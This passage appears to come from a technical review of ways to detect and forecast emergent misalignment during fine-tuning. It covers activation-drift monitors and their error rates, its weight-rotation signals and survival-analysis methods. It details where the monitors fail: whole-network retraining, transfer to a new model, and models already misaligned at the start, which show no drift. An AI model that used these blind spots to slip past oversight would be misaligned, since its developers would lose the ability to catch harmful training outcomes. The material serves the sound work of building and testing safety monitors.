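To find the harmlessness direction, the researchers gave the original model five instructions to be safe and five to disregard safety. They combined each instruction with 30 questions and recorded the activations at one layer just before the model replied. They then subtracted the average for the unsafe instructions from the average for the safe ones and scaled the result to length 1. They repeated this for each trait and kept the directions fixed from then on.

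Write h(k) for the average activation on the 115 neutral prompts at checkpoint k, h(0) for the same average before fine-tuning, and d for a trait's direction. The drift along that trait is

drift(k) = [h(k) − h(0)] · d / ‖h(0)‖

The product with d gives the part of the movement along the trait's direction. Dividing by the length of the starting activation, ‖h(0)‖, makes the models comparable, because their activations differ in size by a factor of about 80.

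For the outcome measure, each checkpoint answered 72 questions once, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30. The threshold for a dangerous checkpoint is 6 per cent misaligned answers, which means at least five when all 72 are usable.

The researchers fitted the monitor on 48 runs, with three seeds for each combination of four models and four datasets. The datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. For each model, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to estimate the misaligned-answer rate from the seven drift values. They also used these runs to choose the 6 per cent line. They then applied the monitors to 36 runs on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation,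 and number sequences with sinister associations. Those runs supplied the 468 test checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour | 36.9% | – |
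| Seven random directions | 43.9% | – |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the change in weights | 50.2% | 16.7% |

(The study gives the false alarms for unrelated and random directions only in a chart.)

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each represents a character trait as a single direction in a model's activations. The one used here is the difference between the model's average activations when it writes evil answers and when it writes helpful ones. It caught almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven directions but wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Replacing its linear formula with a random forest cut false alarms to 8.4 per cent but raised misses to 14.7 per cent. Training loss missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints, probably because a model can learn harmful examples as smoothly as harmless ones.

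The seven directions clearly beat these baselines, even though Nghiem and colleagues favoured most of the alternatives by reporting, for each, the formula that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints on the test runs. Their own figure of 2.0 per cent is less secure, because the fitting data gave little reason to choose the random forest over gradient boosting, which had a slightly higher AUROC and slightly lower accuracy on the fitting runs. On the test runs, gradient boosting wrongly flagged 11.6 per cent of safe checkpoints.

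The test runs also made part of the task easy, because all 12 runs on number sequences stayed safe and all 24 runs on financial advice and misinformation became dangerous. A rule that flagged every checkpoint of those 24 runs would catch every dangerous checkpoint and wrongly flag 95 of the 251 safe ones, or 38 per cent. All five of the monitor's false alarms were among those 95, so its false-alarm rate was about 5 per cent in the 24 runs, where the open question was when the model became dangerous, and zero in the other runs. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that uses only the number of training steps, which might have done well on these runs.

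A monitor also may not need all seven directions. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together gave the same decisions as all seven. Another set of three (harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness) had the best worst-case AUROC on the fitting runs, but it missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. Four fitting datasets were evidently too few to choose reliably between the two sets.

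### A harmless twin for each harmful run

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a monitor might detect only that training has taken place. To check this, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of stories that endorse recklessness in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They trained each of the four models on 1,000 reckless stories and, separately, on the 1,000 matching safe ones, with three seeds each, for a total of 24 runs.

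The reckless stories produced average misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4 per cent by the end of training, and the safe stories less than 0.5 per cent. Safe training still moved the activations a long way. In Llama, they drifted 72 per cent as far as with reckless stories, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only 21 per cent as high. Without refitting, the monitors missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses came from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

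This is stronger evidence than the main test because the harmful and harmless runs share their prompts, but it covers only short runs. In a harmless run of 626 steps, about five times as long, the activations drifted enough that an alarm using only the main axis of drift would have flagged about 69 per cent of the checkpoints. The researchers fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the fitting data and including the step count in the formula. The revised alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in the long harmful runs, with almost no false alarms.

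### Little warning, but a cheap screen

The monitor gave very little advance notice, since most alarms came at the onset and none more than 20 steps early. Llama had the longest average lead time on financial advice, ten steps, which is one interval between measurements. Even these small differences may be noise. At a true rate of 6 per cent, a test with 72 answers has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so chance could easily move the measured onset by a checkpoint in either direction.

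When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the answers from the final checkpoints, it put each of the 36 runs on the same side of the 6 per cent line as the original judge had. Most of the runs had moved well away from the line by then, so this agreement is weaker evidence about the onset.

The monitor needs less computation than the behavioural test. Each reading takes one pass over the 115 prompts and a little arithmetic, whereas the behavioural test generates 72 answers and sends each to the judge twice. But fitting the monitor required running the behavioural test at 156 checkpoints per model, from 12 complete runs. A developer would have to monitor more than a dozen further runs of the same model to save as much computation as the fitting used, and more than that if the alarms often triggered the full test.

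### Where the monitor failed

Those savings also depend on the monitor staying accurate when conditions change. The table below gives its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of dangerous checkpoints it flags and the share of safe ones it passes. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 50 per cent. Several figures follow from the error rates Nghiem and colleagues report.

| What was new to the random-forest monitor | Balanced accuracy |
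|---|---|
| Seeds only, on the four fitting datasets | 94.7% |
| One of the four fitting datasets at a time | 71.7% |
| The three test datasets | 98.1% |
| Stories about extreme sports | 96.4% |
| Retraining of the whole network | 89.1% |
| A different model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 96.3% |
| A different model, Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 50.0% |
| A model that was already misaligned at the start | 50.0% |

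The drop from 94.7 to 71.7 per cent comes from holding out whole datasets instead of seeds. Most of the errors appeared when the researchers held out the dataset of bad medical advice. The monitor then missed 85 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama's medical runs, and all of them in Qwen's and Gemma's. Testing on the three datasets was less demanding than it appears, since financial advice resembles medical advice and the misinformation set includes medical questions.

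Nghiem and colleagues investigated this by leaving out all three advice datasets. With the extreme-sports runs in the fitting data, the monitor missed 7.6 per cent of the dangerous advice checkpoints. Without those runs it missed 68 per cent, because the fitting data then contained no dangerous examples from Qwen or Gemma and only three from Llama. The fitting data apparently needs enough dangerous examples, but they do not have to match the subject of the new data. A developer who has never produced the harm in a particular model has no dangerous examples from that model on which to fit such a monitor.

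The monitor missed more cases after the whole network was retrained because its risk estimates were too low. Drift reached its full size within ten steps, compared with about 60 with the small add-on, so its size no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed. Lowering the alarm threshold would have cut the misses from 22 to 9 per cent, but finding the right threshold required looking at the test results. Even rewording the instructions that define the seven directions raised the misses in the main test from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent, with almost no change in AUROC.

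Transfer to a new model was unpredictable. The random forest monitor fitted on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4 but missed all of them in the larger Qwen, even though the four included a smaller Qwen. A simpler linear formula missed 34.5 per cent there. Refitting the random forest on the larger Qwen's own runs reduced its misses to 16.4 per cent.

The monitor failed on models that were already misaligned because drift measures movement from the starting point, so a model that starts out misaligned has a drift of zero. The original monitor never raised an alarm on these runs at any danger line tried between 5 and 30 per cent. After refitting, it flagged every checkpoint when the line was set at 15 per cent or lower. It became usable only near 22 per cent, where it missed about a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged a tenth of the safe ones.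 Before relying on drift, an evaluator needs a full behavioural test of the starting model.

### Signals that did not line up with behaviour

Other researchers have looked inside the model for a visible turning point, which would require no fitting. A 2025 study by Turner and colleagues reported a sudden rotation in a model's weights as emergent misalignment set in. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same rotation in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order.

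Their main signal compares the weights v of the small add-on at three moments:

cos( v(t + 5) − v(t), v(t − 5) − v(t) )

This measure is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they turn back on themselves. It rose sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with a change in the misalignment rate and did not recur in the later phases. The weights swung back and forth throughout, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the training updates was no better a signal. It had one isolated spike near step 200, which the researchers considered spurious.

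This result conflicts with the trait-space study less than it seems to, because the two studies measured different things. Rao and colleagues tracked how the weights changed direction and looked for a spike at the right moment. Nghiem and colleagues tracked activations and used labelled runs to learn which changes accompanied misalignment. In their comparison, too, the overall size of the weight change was a poor signal, missing half of the dangerous checkpoints. When they measured that change in each layer and fitted a formula to it, the misses fell to 17 per cent, so the weights contain usable information.

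*An Emergent Mirage* is also a much smaller test. It reports the internal signals for one model and one dataset, and uses plots to assess how well they match behaviour, without an error rate or any held-out runs. It also seems to compare the spike at step 200 in runs with a very small add-on to misalignment rates in runs with a larger one. It is good evidence against relying on a single spike in the weights, but it does not test a fitted monitor.

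Its finding about the training data applies more widely. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. A signal chosen on the original data might therefore have tracked answer length instead of harmfulness. Harmful and harmless runs should match in answer length as well as in prompts. The extreme-sports comparison guarantees only matching prompts, because GPT-4o wrote the safe stories separately.

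## Estimating later risk from a series of results

The trait-space monitor of Nghiem and colleagues estimates how misaligned a model is now. Forecasting requires a formula that links today's readings to harm that begins later. Medical researchers have long fitted such formulas to repeated blood tests and later illness, and landmark analysis, hazard models and joint models, the main methods, come from their work.

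### Starting from a fixed moment

In landmark analysis, the evaluator picks a landmark time s, sets aside every system in which the harm has already begun, and asks which of the others turn harmful within the forecast horizon h. If x(s) summarizes the readings in the look-back window, a common formula is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b · x(s), where p = P( s < T ≤ s + h | T > s, x(s) )

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of harm. Each extra unit of signal multiplies those odds by e^b. The evaluator estimates a and b from past runs.

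When the signal is a simple flag, an evaluator can estimate later risk by counting. For example, if 8 of 40 training runs have turned harmful by step 100, the analysis uses the remaining 32.

| Status at step 100 | Runs | Harmful by step 200 | Still harmless at step 200 | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Not flagged | 24 | 3 | 21 | 12.5% |
| Total | 32 | 9 | 23 | 28% |

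The detection rate is 6 of 9 (67 per cent), and the false-alarm rate is 2 of 23 (9 per cent). Because there were only nine harmful runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 30 to 93 per cent.

If the monitor also flags the 8 runs that were harmful before step 100, and the evaluator counts them as successes, the detection rate rises to 14 of 17, or 82 per cent, although the monitor has not predicted any more cases of later harm. The false-alarm rate stays the same, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. Most of the trait-space monitor's correct flags were for runs that were already harmful.

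Cancer researchers adopted landmark analysis in the 1980s to avoid a related error. A patient has to survive long enough for a tumour to shrink, which biased survival comparisons in favour of patients whose tumours shrank. Landmark analysis removes this bias by sorting patients by their condition at a fixed date and counting only deaths after it.

The method assumes that the systems still harmless at the landmark step s resemble the systems the evaluator will later make forecasts for. A rule fitted at step 100 therefore applies only to runs that are still harmless at step 100, and could be useless for runs that become harmful sooner. A late landmark also leaves few onsets of harmful behaviour to learn from. Evaluators can use more of the data by repeating the analysis at steps 50, 100 and 150, as long as they still split the data by run.

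Researchers also have to test for the outcome at the landmark itself. If the landmark is step 100 but the last full behavioural test was at step 60, a run that looks harmless may already have started behaving harmfully, and an alarm at step 100 would wrongly count as early.

### Runs that stop early and models that retire

The example assumed that every run continued to step 200. Suppose instead that the developer ended 8 of the 24 unflagged runs at step 150, while they were still harmless. These runs are censored, meaning that nobody knows whether they would have turned harmful after step 150. Counting them as harmless gives a risk of 3 in 24, or 12.5 per cent, which is too low. Dropping them gives 3 in 16, or 19 per cent, which is too high because it discards 50 harmless steps from each.

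A method that Kaplan and Meier published in 1958 uses each run for as long as it lasted. If one of the three harmful runs turned before step 150, the risk up to that point was 1 in 24. Fifteen runs then remained, and two of them turned harmful. The estimated chance of staying harmless throughout is

(1 − 1/24) × (1 − 2/15) = 0.83

which makes the risk 17 per cent. The calculation assumes that the 8 runs that stopped would have gone on to do as well or badly as the 15 that continued. That fails if the developer stopped them because their scores looked worrying.

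A retired model can no longer cause the harm, so statisticians call retirement a competing event rather than censoring. Suppose a developer has 100 models in use. In the first month 10 turn harmful, and the developer then retires 40 of the others. In the second month 10 of the remaining 50 turn harmful. Over the two months, 20 per cent of the models caused harm. Treating the retirements as censoring gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, which estimates the share that would have caused harm if no models had been retired, assuming the retired models were as risky as the rest.

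An evaluator forecasting actual harm wants the 20 per cent. Over many periods, the general formula is

P(harm by time h) = Σ S(u − 1) × λ(u), summed over u = 1 to h

where S(u − 1) is the chance that neither harm nor retirement has happened before period u, and λ(u) is the chance of harm in that period for a model still in use. In the example this is 1 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.20.

A patch can also be a competing event if it permanently removes the harm. More often, it produces a changed system with its own risk, so the evaluator has to end the old record at the patch and start a new one. If the alarm prompted the patch, the evaluator can no longer tell from the record whether the forecast was right.

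### Accuracy at a given time

An ordinary AUROC ignores when harm began. A time-dependent AUROC fixes the landmark and the horizon, and compares only systems that were harmless at s:

AUROC(s, h) = P( forecast for i > forecast for j | s < Tᵢ ≤ s + h, Tⱼ > s + h )

Here, i is a system that turns harmful within the horizon and j is one that does not. In the landmark example, the 9 harmful and 23 harmless runs make 207 pairs. The flag ranks 126 of them correctly and ties on 75, with each tie again counting as half, so the AUROC is 163.5 / 207, or 0.79. Adding the 8 earlier cases would raise the AUROC to 0.87.

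AUROC measures only ranking. The Brier score also penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low. It is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 75 per cent for the flagged runs and 12.5 per cent for the others scores 0.13, compared with 0.20 for forecasting the average risk of 28 per cent for every run. Both figures would probably be a little worse on new runs, because these runs also supplied the probabilities.

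A Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score from forecasting the base rate for every system. If only 1 per cent of systems turn harmful, forecasting a 1 per cent risk for all of them scores 0.0099, which is close to the perfect score of 0 even though the forecast identifies none of the harmful systems.

Censoring affects both measures because the outcome of a run that stopped early is missing. The usual correction gives more weight to similar runs whose outcomes the evaluator observed. If half of the comparable runs stopped before the end of the horizon, each of the others counts twice.

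### Estimating the risk at each step

Landmark analysis throws away the 8 runs that turned harmful before step 100, although their early readings may be informative. A hazard model uses them. The hazard is the probability that harm begins at a particular step, given that it has not begun already. In discrete time, a typical model is

log( λ(t) / (1 − λ(t)) ) = αₜ + β · x(t − 1)

The evaluator makes one row of data for each run at each step and stops adding rows after the onset. Censored runs contribute rows until they end. The terms αₜ let the underlying risk vary from step to step, and β measures how much the latest reading adds. The reading has to come from step t − 1 or earlier, because a reading taken after the harm began can't predict it.

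To forecast over a longer horizon, the evaluator multiplies the chances of staying harmless:

P( s < T ≤ s + h | T > s ) = 1 − (1 − λ(s + 1)) × … × (1 − λ(s + h))

Small hazards add up. A risk of 2 per cent at each step becomes 18 per cent over ten steps.

At step 100, the evaluator has the reading this formula requires for step 101, but the hazard at step 110 depends on a reading that does not exist yet. Assuming that the signal will stay at its latest value underestimates the risk when the signal is rising. A landmark model avoids this problem by relating the latest reading directly to harm over the whole horizon.

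The model above also assumes that a given reading raises the odds of harm by the same factor at every step. Cox's 1972 continuous-time model has a corresponding assumption, called "proportional hazards". This assumption can easily fail in fine-tuning. In the trait-space study, a long harmless run drifted far enough to set off false alarms, so the same amount of drift evidently indicated a different level of risk late in training. One remedy is to let β change with t, but estimating it then requires more onsets.

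### Modelling the path behind noisy readings

Hazard models usually treat each reading as exact. When readings are noisy, β comes out too close to zero, for the same reason that noise weakens a correlation. A joint model separates the reading y(t) from the true value m(t), and links the hazard to the true value:

y(t) = m(t) + noise

m(t) = b₀ + b₁ · t

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp( α · m(t) )

Each run has its own starting level b₀ and slope b₁, which vary around the average for all runs. λ₀(t) is the underlying risk, and α measures how strongly the true value affects a run's risk. Because the joint model fits the scores and the risk together, it also accounts for readings that are missing because a run turned harmful. For example, if four runs have steady scores of 2, 2, 2 and 8, and the run scoring 8 turns harmful and drops out, the average falls from 3.5 to 2 although no run has improved. The joint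 model can also extend each run's path past the landmark, which supplies the future values that a hazard model lacks.

These estimates depend on the assumed shape of the path. A straight line will smooth over a sudden change, such as the drop Kaplan found with reasoning turned on once 90 per cent of the training data was harmful. Persistent noise can also distort the estimates. If the same set of questions is used throughout and happens to suit a run, every reading of that run will be too favourable, and the error will appear in the joint model as a real difference between runs.

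Stone, Lloyd and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectories of Change in Acute Dynamic Risk Ratings*, fitted joint models to data on 3,421 people on parole in New Zealand. Every week or two, supervision officers scored each person on seven changeable problems, including anger, drug use and unemployment, for a total between 0 and 14. The outcome was any reconviction, including for breaking parole conditions. Most reoffending led to a return to prison, which ended the person's scores, so the missing data were far from random. The researchers moved the outcome by one week so that every score preceded it.

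They compared two kinds of joint model. One gave each person an individual path, as in the formulas above, and the other sorted people into four groups, each with a typical path. Across three eight-week windows, the individual-path model had time-dependent AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.76, compared with 0.68 to 0.74 for the group model. The individual-path model also had the better Brier score in every window.

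The groups show how misleading a trend can be. Of the people whose scores fell fastest, 84 per cent reoffended, compared with 83 per cent of those whose scores rose. The fast improvers had started from a much higher score, 8.2 compared with 4.9, and some of their improvement may have been due to chance or inaccurate scoring. But these percentages cannot be used as forecasts, because the model used the time of reoffending to form the groups.

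### What the earlier readings add

Repeating a test is worthwhile only if the series predicts better than a single result. There are several simple ways to summarize it.

| Readings | First | Latest | Average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The rising series has the same average as the falling one and the same latest value as the flat one, so neither summary alone is enough to tell all three apart. Which summary predicts best depends on how quickly the true value changes relative to the noise.

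If the true value is stable, averaging several readings predicts later harm much better than a single reading does. In the earlier example of a signal that is half noise, one reading correlates with later harm at 0.57. If the errors are independent, the average of five readings has a reliability of 0.83 and correlates with later harm at 0.73. If the true value is rising steadily, that average estimates what the value was two readings before the latest one.

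The slope of a series of readings is much noisier than their average. When the noise in one reading has variance σ², the average of five readings has a noise variance of 0.2σ². The rise across the same five readings, estimated from a fitted line, has a noise variance of 1.6σ², eight times as much. A trend is therefore worth including only if it provides a lot of information about later harm.

*Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism* (Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) used the parole data to compare ways of predicting reoffending in the following week or two. It followed the same 3,421 people. *Examining Trajectories of Change on the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-Entry* (Rieger, Perley-Robertson and Serin, 2024) describes the design, which had 68,667 weekly assessments and an average follow-up of 17.8 weeks. The predictors compared were the first score, the latest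 score, the average of all scores so far, and averages of the latest two to eight scores. The latest score improved on the first score and on each person's fixed risk factors, such as criminal history. It also fitted the data better than the average of earlier scores.

The gain in accuracy was modest. Lloyd's earlier thesis on the New Zealand parole data, *Can a Dynamic Risk Instrument Make Short-Term Predictions in "Real Time"?*, found that reassessment significantly increased the time-dependent AUROC only some of the time. Stone, Spivak and colleagues (2022) found in *Clients' Current Presentation Yields Best Prediction of Criminal Recidivism* that a person's current level and recent rate of change fitted the outcomes better than the whole history, but that the models ranked people about equally well. Fixed risk factors accounted for most of the ability to distinguish reoffenders from others.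 For AI systems, the comparable baseline is the model, the training data and the number of steps.

Change scores need particular care. In a formula that contains the first score F and the change from F to the latest score L,

b · F + c · (L − F) = (b − c) · F + c · L

so the change adds exactly what the latest score would have added. Davies, Lloyd and Polaschek make this point in a review of the research: change may appear to predict reoffending only because the newer assessment is more accurate. To find out whether the direction of movement matters, an evaluator has to add the slope to a model that already contains the latest value. A thesis on 966 high-risk men, *An Investigation of How Change in Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors Affects...*, did this. The latest score predicted best, and neither averages nor measures of change clearly improved on it.

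Reassessment does not always improve prediction. Public Safety Canada's *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time* cites six studies in which it did and one exception, a study of adolescents by Viljoen, Gray and colleagues. Rieger and colleagues found another exception among about 11,400 people under supervision in Iowa, whose latest scores on the New Zealand scale predicted no better than their first. Officers completed the full scale only every three months, and the scores hardly changed. The researchers had expected small changes partly because Iowa's system fills in answers automatically, and they suggest that officers may not have used the scale as intended.

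The New Zealand results support using the latest value for people whose circumstances change from week to week, but this may not hold for AI systems. With 72 answers per checkpoint, as in the trait-space study, a single behavioural score is noisy enough that a short average could predict better. An evaluator should compare all four summaries on unseen runs, with the first value and the training details as the baseline.

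### Survival analyses of language models

Survival analysis is the statistical study of how long it takes for an event to happen. Researchers have begun to apply it to language models, though the two examples below concern ordinary failures, not harmful behaviour.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied how long a model sticks to a correct answer under pressure. It used 700 questions and nine models, and kept only the conversations in which the first answer was right. Up to eight follow-up messages then challenged the model, for instance by appealing to experts or being rude. The first wrong answer counted as the onset of inconsistency, and conversations that stayed correct through all eight rounds were censored. The data contained 36,951 turns.

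The main signal was the change in meaning from one user message to the next, which the researchers measured with a separate language model. In a Cox model, abrupt changes were associated with a much higher hazard, more than four times as high for GPT-4o. The signal in the Cox model comes only just before the outcome, because the user's message immediately precedes the answer. A forecast two rounds ahead would need messages that the user has not written yet.

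The researchers also fitted accelerated failure time models, in which the signal stretches or shortens the expected time to failure:

log T = μ + σ · ε

Here μ depends on the signals, ε is random variation and σ sets its size. The accelerated models and the Cox models ranked conversations almost equally well. Their concordance index, the share of comparable pairs in which the conversation with the higher predicted risk failed first, was between 0.86 and 0.87 for both. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.18 for the accelerated models and 0.34 for the Cox models. Forecasting 50 per cent for every conversation would have scored 0.25, so the Cox models' probabilities were very poor. Li and colleagues attribute this to effects that change over the conversation, which violates the Cox models' assumption of proportional hazards.

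The accelerated models' scores also raise doubts. One model had a Brier score of 0.000 in the eighth round, which requires nearly every forecast to be both certain and correct. The calculation may have left out conversations that were still correct at that point. Only failures would then remain, so a model that predicted certain failure for every conversation would score perfectly.

Li and colleagues used an accelerated model as a monitor that raised an alarm when the estimated chance of failure in the next two rounds crossed a threshold set on the training data. They tested it on 140 conversations, 88 of which failed. The monitor raised an alarm before 76 per cent of the failures, with a median lead time of two rounds, and raised a false alarm in 19 per cent of the other 52 conversations. A simple threshold on the change in meaning gave early alarms for 62 per cent of the failures and false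 alarms in 32 per cent of the other conversations.

These are real forecasts only if their inputs were available when each forecast was made. The accelerated models use summaries of each conversation, including a running total of the changes in meaning. If a summary covers the whole conversation, a forecast at round three uses information from later rounds. Longer conversations would also tend to have larger totals, which would make accumulated change look protective. Li and colleagues report such an effect. The Cox model also shows it, and because that model compares conversations at the same round, the summaries cannot explain all of it. But Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed sooner, after a median of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

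Another weakness is the test set, which should have held a fifth of the conversations, or more than 800, but held 140. The researchers also split the data by conversation. Because all nine models faced the same questions and the same kinds of challenge, the same question could appear in both the training and test sets. A stronger validation would hold out whole questions and, at each round, recompute every summary using only the messages sent by then.

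In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed rewards. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and stop, or wait for two at the end. The outcome measured was whether the agent took the single marshmallow, which the rules allowed. They ran 84,540 trials with eight models and varied the agent's persona, whether it saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

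About 17 per cent of the agents gave in, more than a third of them at the first step. After that, the hazard averaged well under 1 per cent per step. A discrete-time hazard model with a separate term for each step can fit this early peak. In this model, giving an agent the persona of a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in at each step by an estimated 8.65. If the adult's risk were 0.5 per cent per step, the child's would be about 4 per cent. Over 20 steps, the adult's total risk would be about 10 per cent and the child's about 57 per cent.

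Some AI models hardly ever failed, some failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral had both early and late peaks in failures. A pooled statistical model with one set of step terms averages these patterns and could give poor forecasts for any particular AI model. The reported median failure time of about 17 steps among the agents that gave in must be a mistake. If half of them had lasted that long, the average over all trials would have been above 17 steps, but the researchers report 16.47.

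The predictors in this study come before the outcome, because the researchers fixed the conditions at the start of each trial. For the same reason, they are not signals in the sense used here, because nothing about the agent is measured again during the trial. The agents' written reasoning could have provided such a measurement, and it contained contradictions more often in agents that gave in late than in those that gave in early. But Bogdanov and colleagues analysed only the reasoning immediately before an agent gave in. Without the reasoning of agents that kept waiting, we cannot tell whether contradictions predict that an agent will give in or are common at that stage of every trial.

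## Choosing the time windows

Every forecast depends on when somebody takes the readings and how far ahead the forecast reaches. An evaluator has four lengths to choose: the measuring interval k between one reading and the next, the look-back window w, the forecast horizon h, and a response gap g, which is the time people need to act on an alarm. With a gap, the probability to estimate becomes

P( s + g < T ≤ s + g + h | readings from s − w to s, and T > s )

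The interval and the look-back window determine the forecast's inputs, so an evaluator can reasonably choose the values that work best on validation runs, which are set aside for such choices. The gap and the horizon determine what the forecast predicts, and choosing them by accuracy would favour whatever is easiest to predict. They should instead depend mainly on how long a response takes and how far ahead a warning is useful.

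### How often to measure

Testing every k steps leaves the onset uncertain by up to k steps. If a test first finds harm at step T′, the harm began at some point after the previous test:

T′ − k < T ≤ T′

For an alarm at step A, the recorded lead time is T′ − A, and the true lead time lies in the range

T′ − A − k < T − A ≤ T′ − A

The true lead time is therefore at most the recorded one. If onsets fall evenly between tests, the recorded lead is too long by about half an interval on average. The trait-space monitor of Nghiem and colleagues had an average recorded lead of 0.4 steps with tests ten steps apart, so its alarms probably came about four steps after onset on average. The order of events is also uncertain. If a model's activations and behaviour both first look abnormal at step 60, either could have changed up to nine steps before the other.

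A longer interval between tests reduces the total amount of testing or allows more answers in each test. Suppose an evaluator can grade 1,200 answers over a 120-step run, and the true rate of harmful answers is 5 per cent. Testing every 10 steps gives 100 answers per test and a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Testing every 40 steps gives 400 answers per test and halves the standard error to 1.1 points, but it locates the onset only to within 40 steps, a third of the run.

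Frequent testing also makes a false onset more likely. A run with a true misalignment rate of 3 per cent is well below the 6 per cent threshold in the trait-space study, but a test of 72 answers will still contain the at least five misaligned answers needed to cross it about 6.5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one false crossing is 58 per cent over 13 checkpoints and 83 per cent over 26. Requiring a second test with fresh answers before recording an onset would cut the 26-checkpoint figure to about 10 per cent.

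Schreiber and Goldstein provide the best evidence on intervals for emergent misalignment. They report saving a checkpoint every 5 steps of their 40-step runs, although many of the steps they list as safe, such as 8, 12 and 36, do not fit that schedule. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task (range 75 to 100 per cent) by the last safe checkpoint. Stopping training there would have kept most of the skill without the measured harm.

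Whether an evaluator finds the last safe checkpoint depends on how often they test. It came at step 8 in two runs, step 12 in a third and step 36 in a fourth. An evaluator who tested only at steps 20 and 40 would have found no safe version in the first three. The last safe checkpoint came even earlier in models trained on reckless medical advice. In 11 of these 12 models it fell between steps 1 and 4, so a schedule that began at step 5 might have missed it in all 11. The twelfth model had no safe checkpoint.

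The right interval also depends on the outcome. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, scores on a truthfulness test began to decline around step 3, while the broader misalignment test showed no lasting gap until after step 36.

The 93 per cent figure is probably somewhat high. Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the end of each run for the latest checkpoint without a significant gap. A noisy test can miss a real difference, so they could have picked a checkpoint where the test missed one, even if an earlier checkpoint had shown significant harm.

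OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they also tried to obtain them by training on one portion of the data at a time. Training on small portions produced no measurable change, and training on large ones skipped past the transition. There is also no good reason to measure very densely to catch a sudden internal shift, since Rao and colleagues found no reproducible shift that consistently predicted the onset.

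Sparse records make forecasting harder. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models and other forecasters the first 20 per cent of a training run and asked them to predict the rest of its curve, which tracked ordinary progress such as loss or reward. Forecasts were much worse for runs that members of the public had logged sparsely, with 7 measurements in each 2 per cent of the run compared with 59 in the better-kept logs. Thinning the better logs to that density, with comparable noise, reproduced 95 per cent of the difference between the two sets of logs in the error of the best curve fitted in hindsight. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast about as well from averages over 2 per cent of a run as from finer averages over 0.2 per cent.

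To choose an interval, an evaluator can measure a few validation runs densely and then discard readings to imitate longer intervals. There are four ways to keep every fourth reading, depending on which reading comes first, and the evaluator should average over all four instead of keeping the one with the longest lead. The evaluator should then use the longest interval that still gives enough warning. Saving the model's weights more often than testing them also helps. If harm appears between steps 50 and 60, the evaluator can test the saved midpoint and halve the range each time to find the onset in at most four more tests, provided that the harm does not come and go.

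### How far to look back

A longer look-back window averages out more noise and makes a trend easier to see, but it also includes older readings that may no longer reflect the system's state, and it delays the first forecast. With readings every 10 steps, a window of ten readings gives no forecast until about step 100, long after the fastest runs in the coding experiments had become misaligned.

Zhao and colleagues compared how well old and recent readings predicted failure, using 100 training runs that failed and 200 healthy ones. A failure was a technical breakdown, such as a collapse in the reward or a jump in the loss from which the run did not recover. The researchers gave two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, different parts of a log that stopped 2 per cent of the planned run before the failure. The models scored an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74 with the last 10 per cent of this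 log and 0.53 to 0.56 with the first 10 per cent, which was about the same as with the run's settings and no log. They scored 0.69 with the first 5 per cent and last 5 per cent combined. The warning signs were evidently recent, at least for these failures at this short distance.

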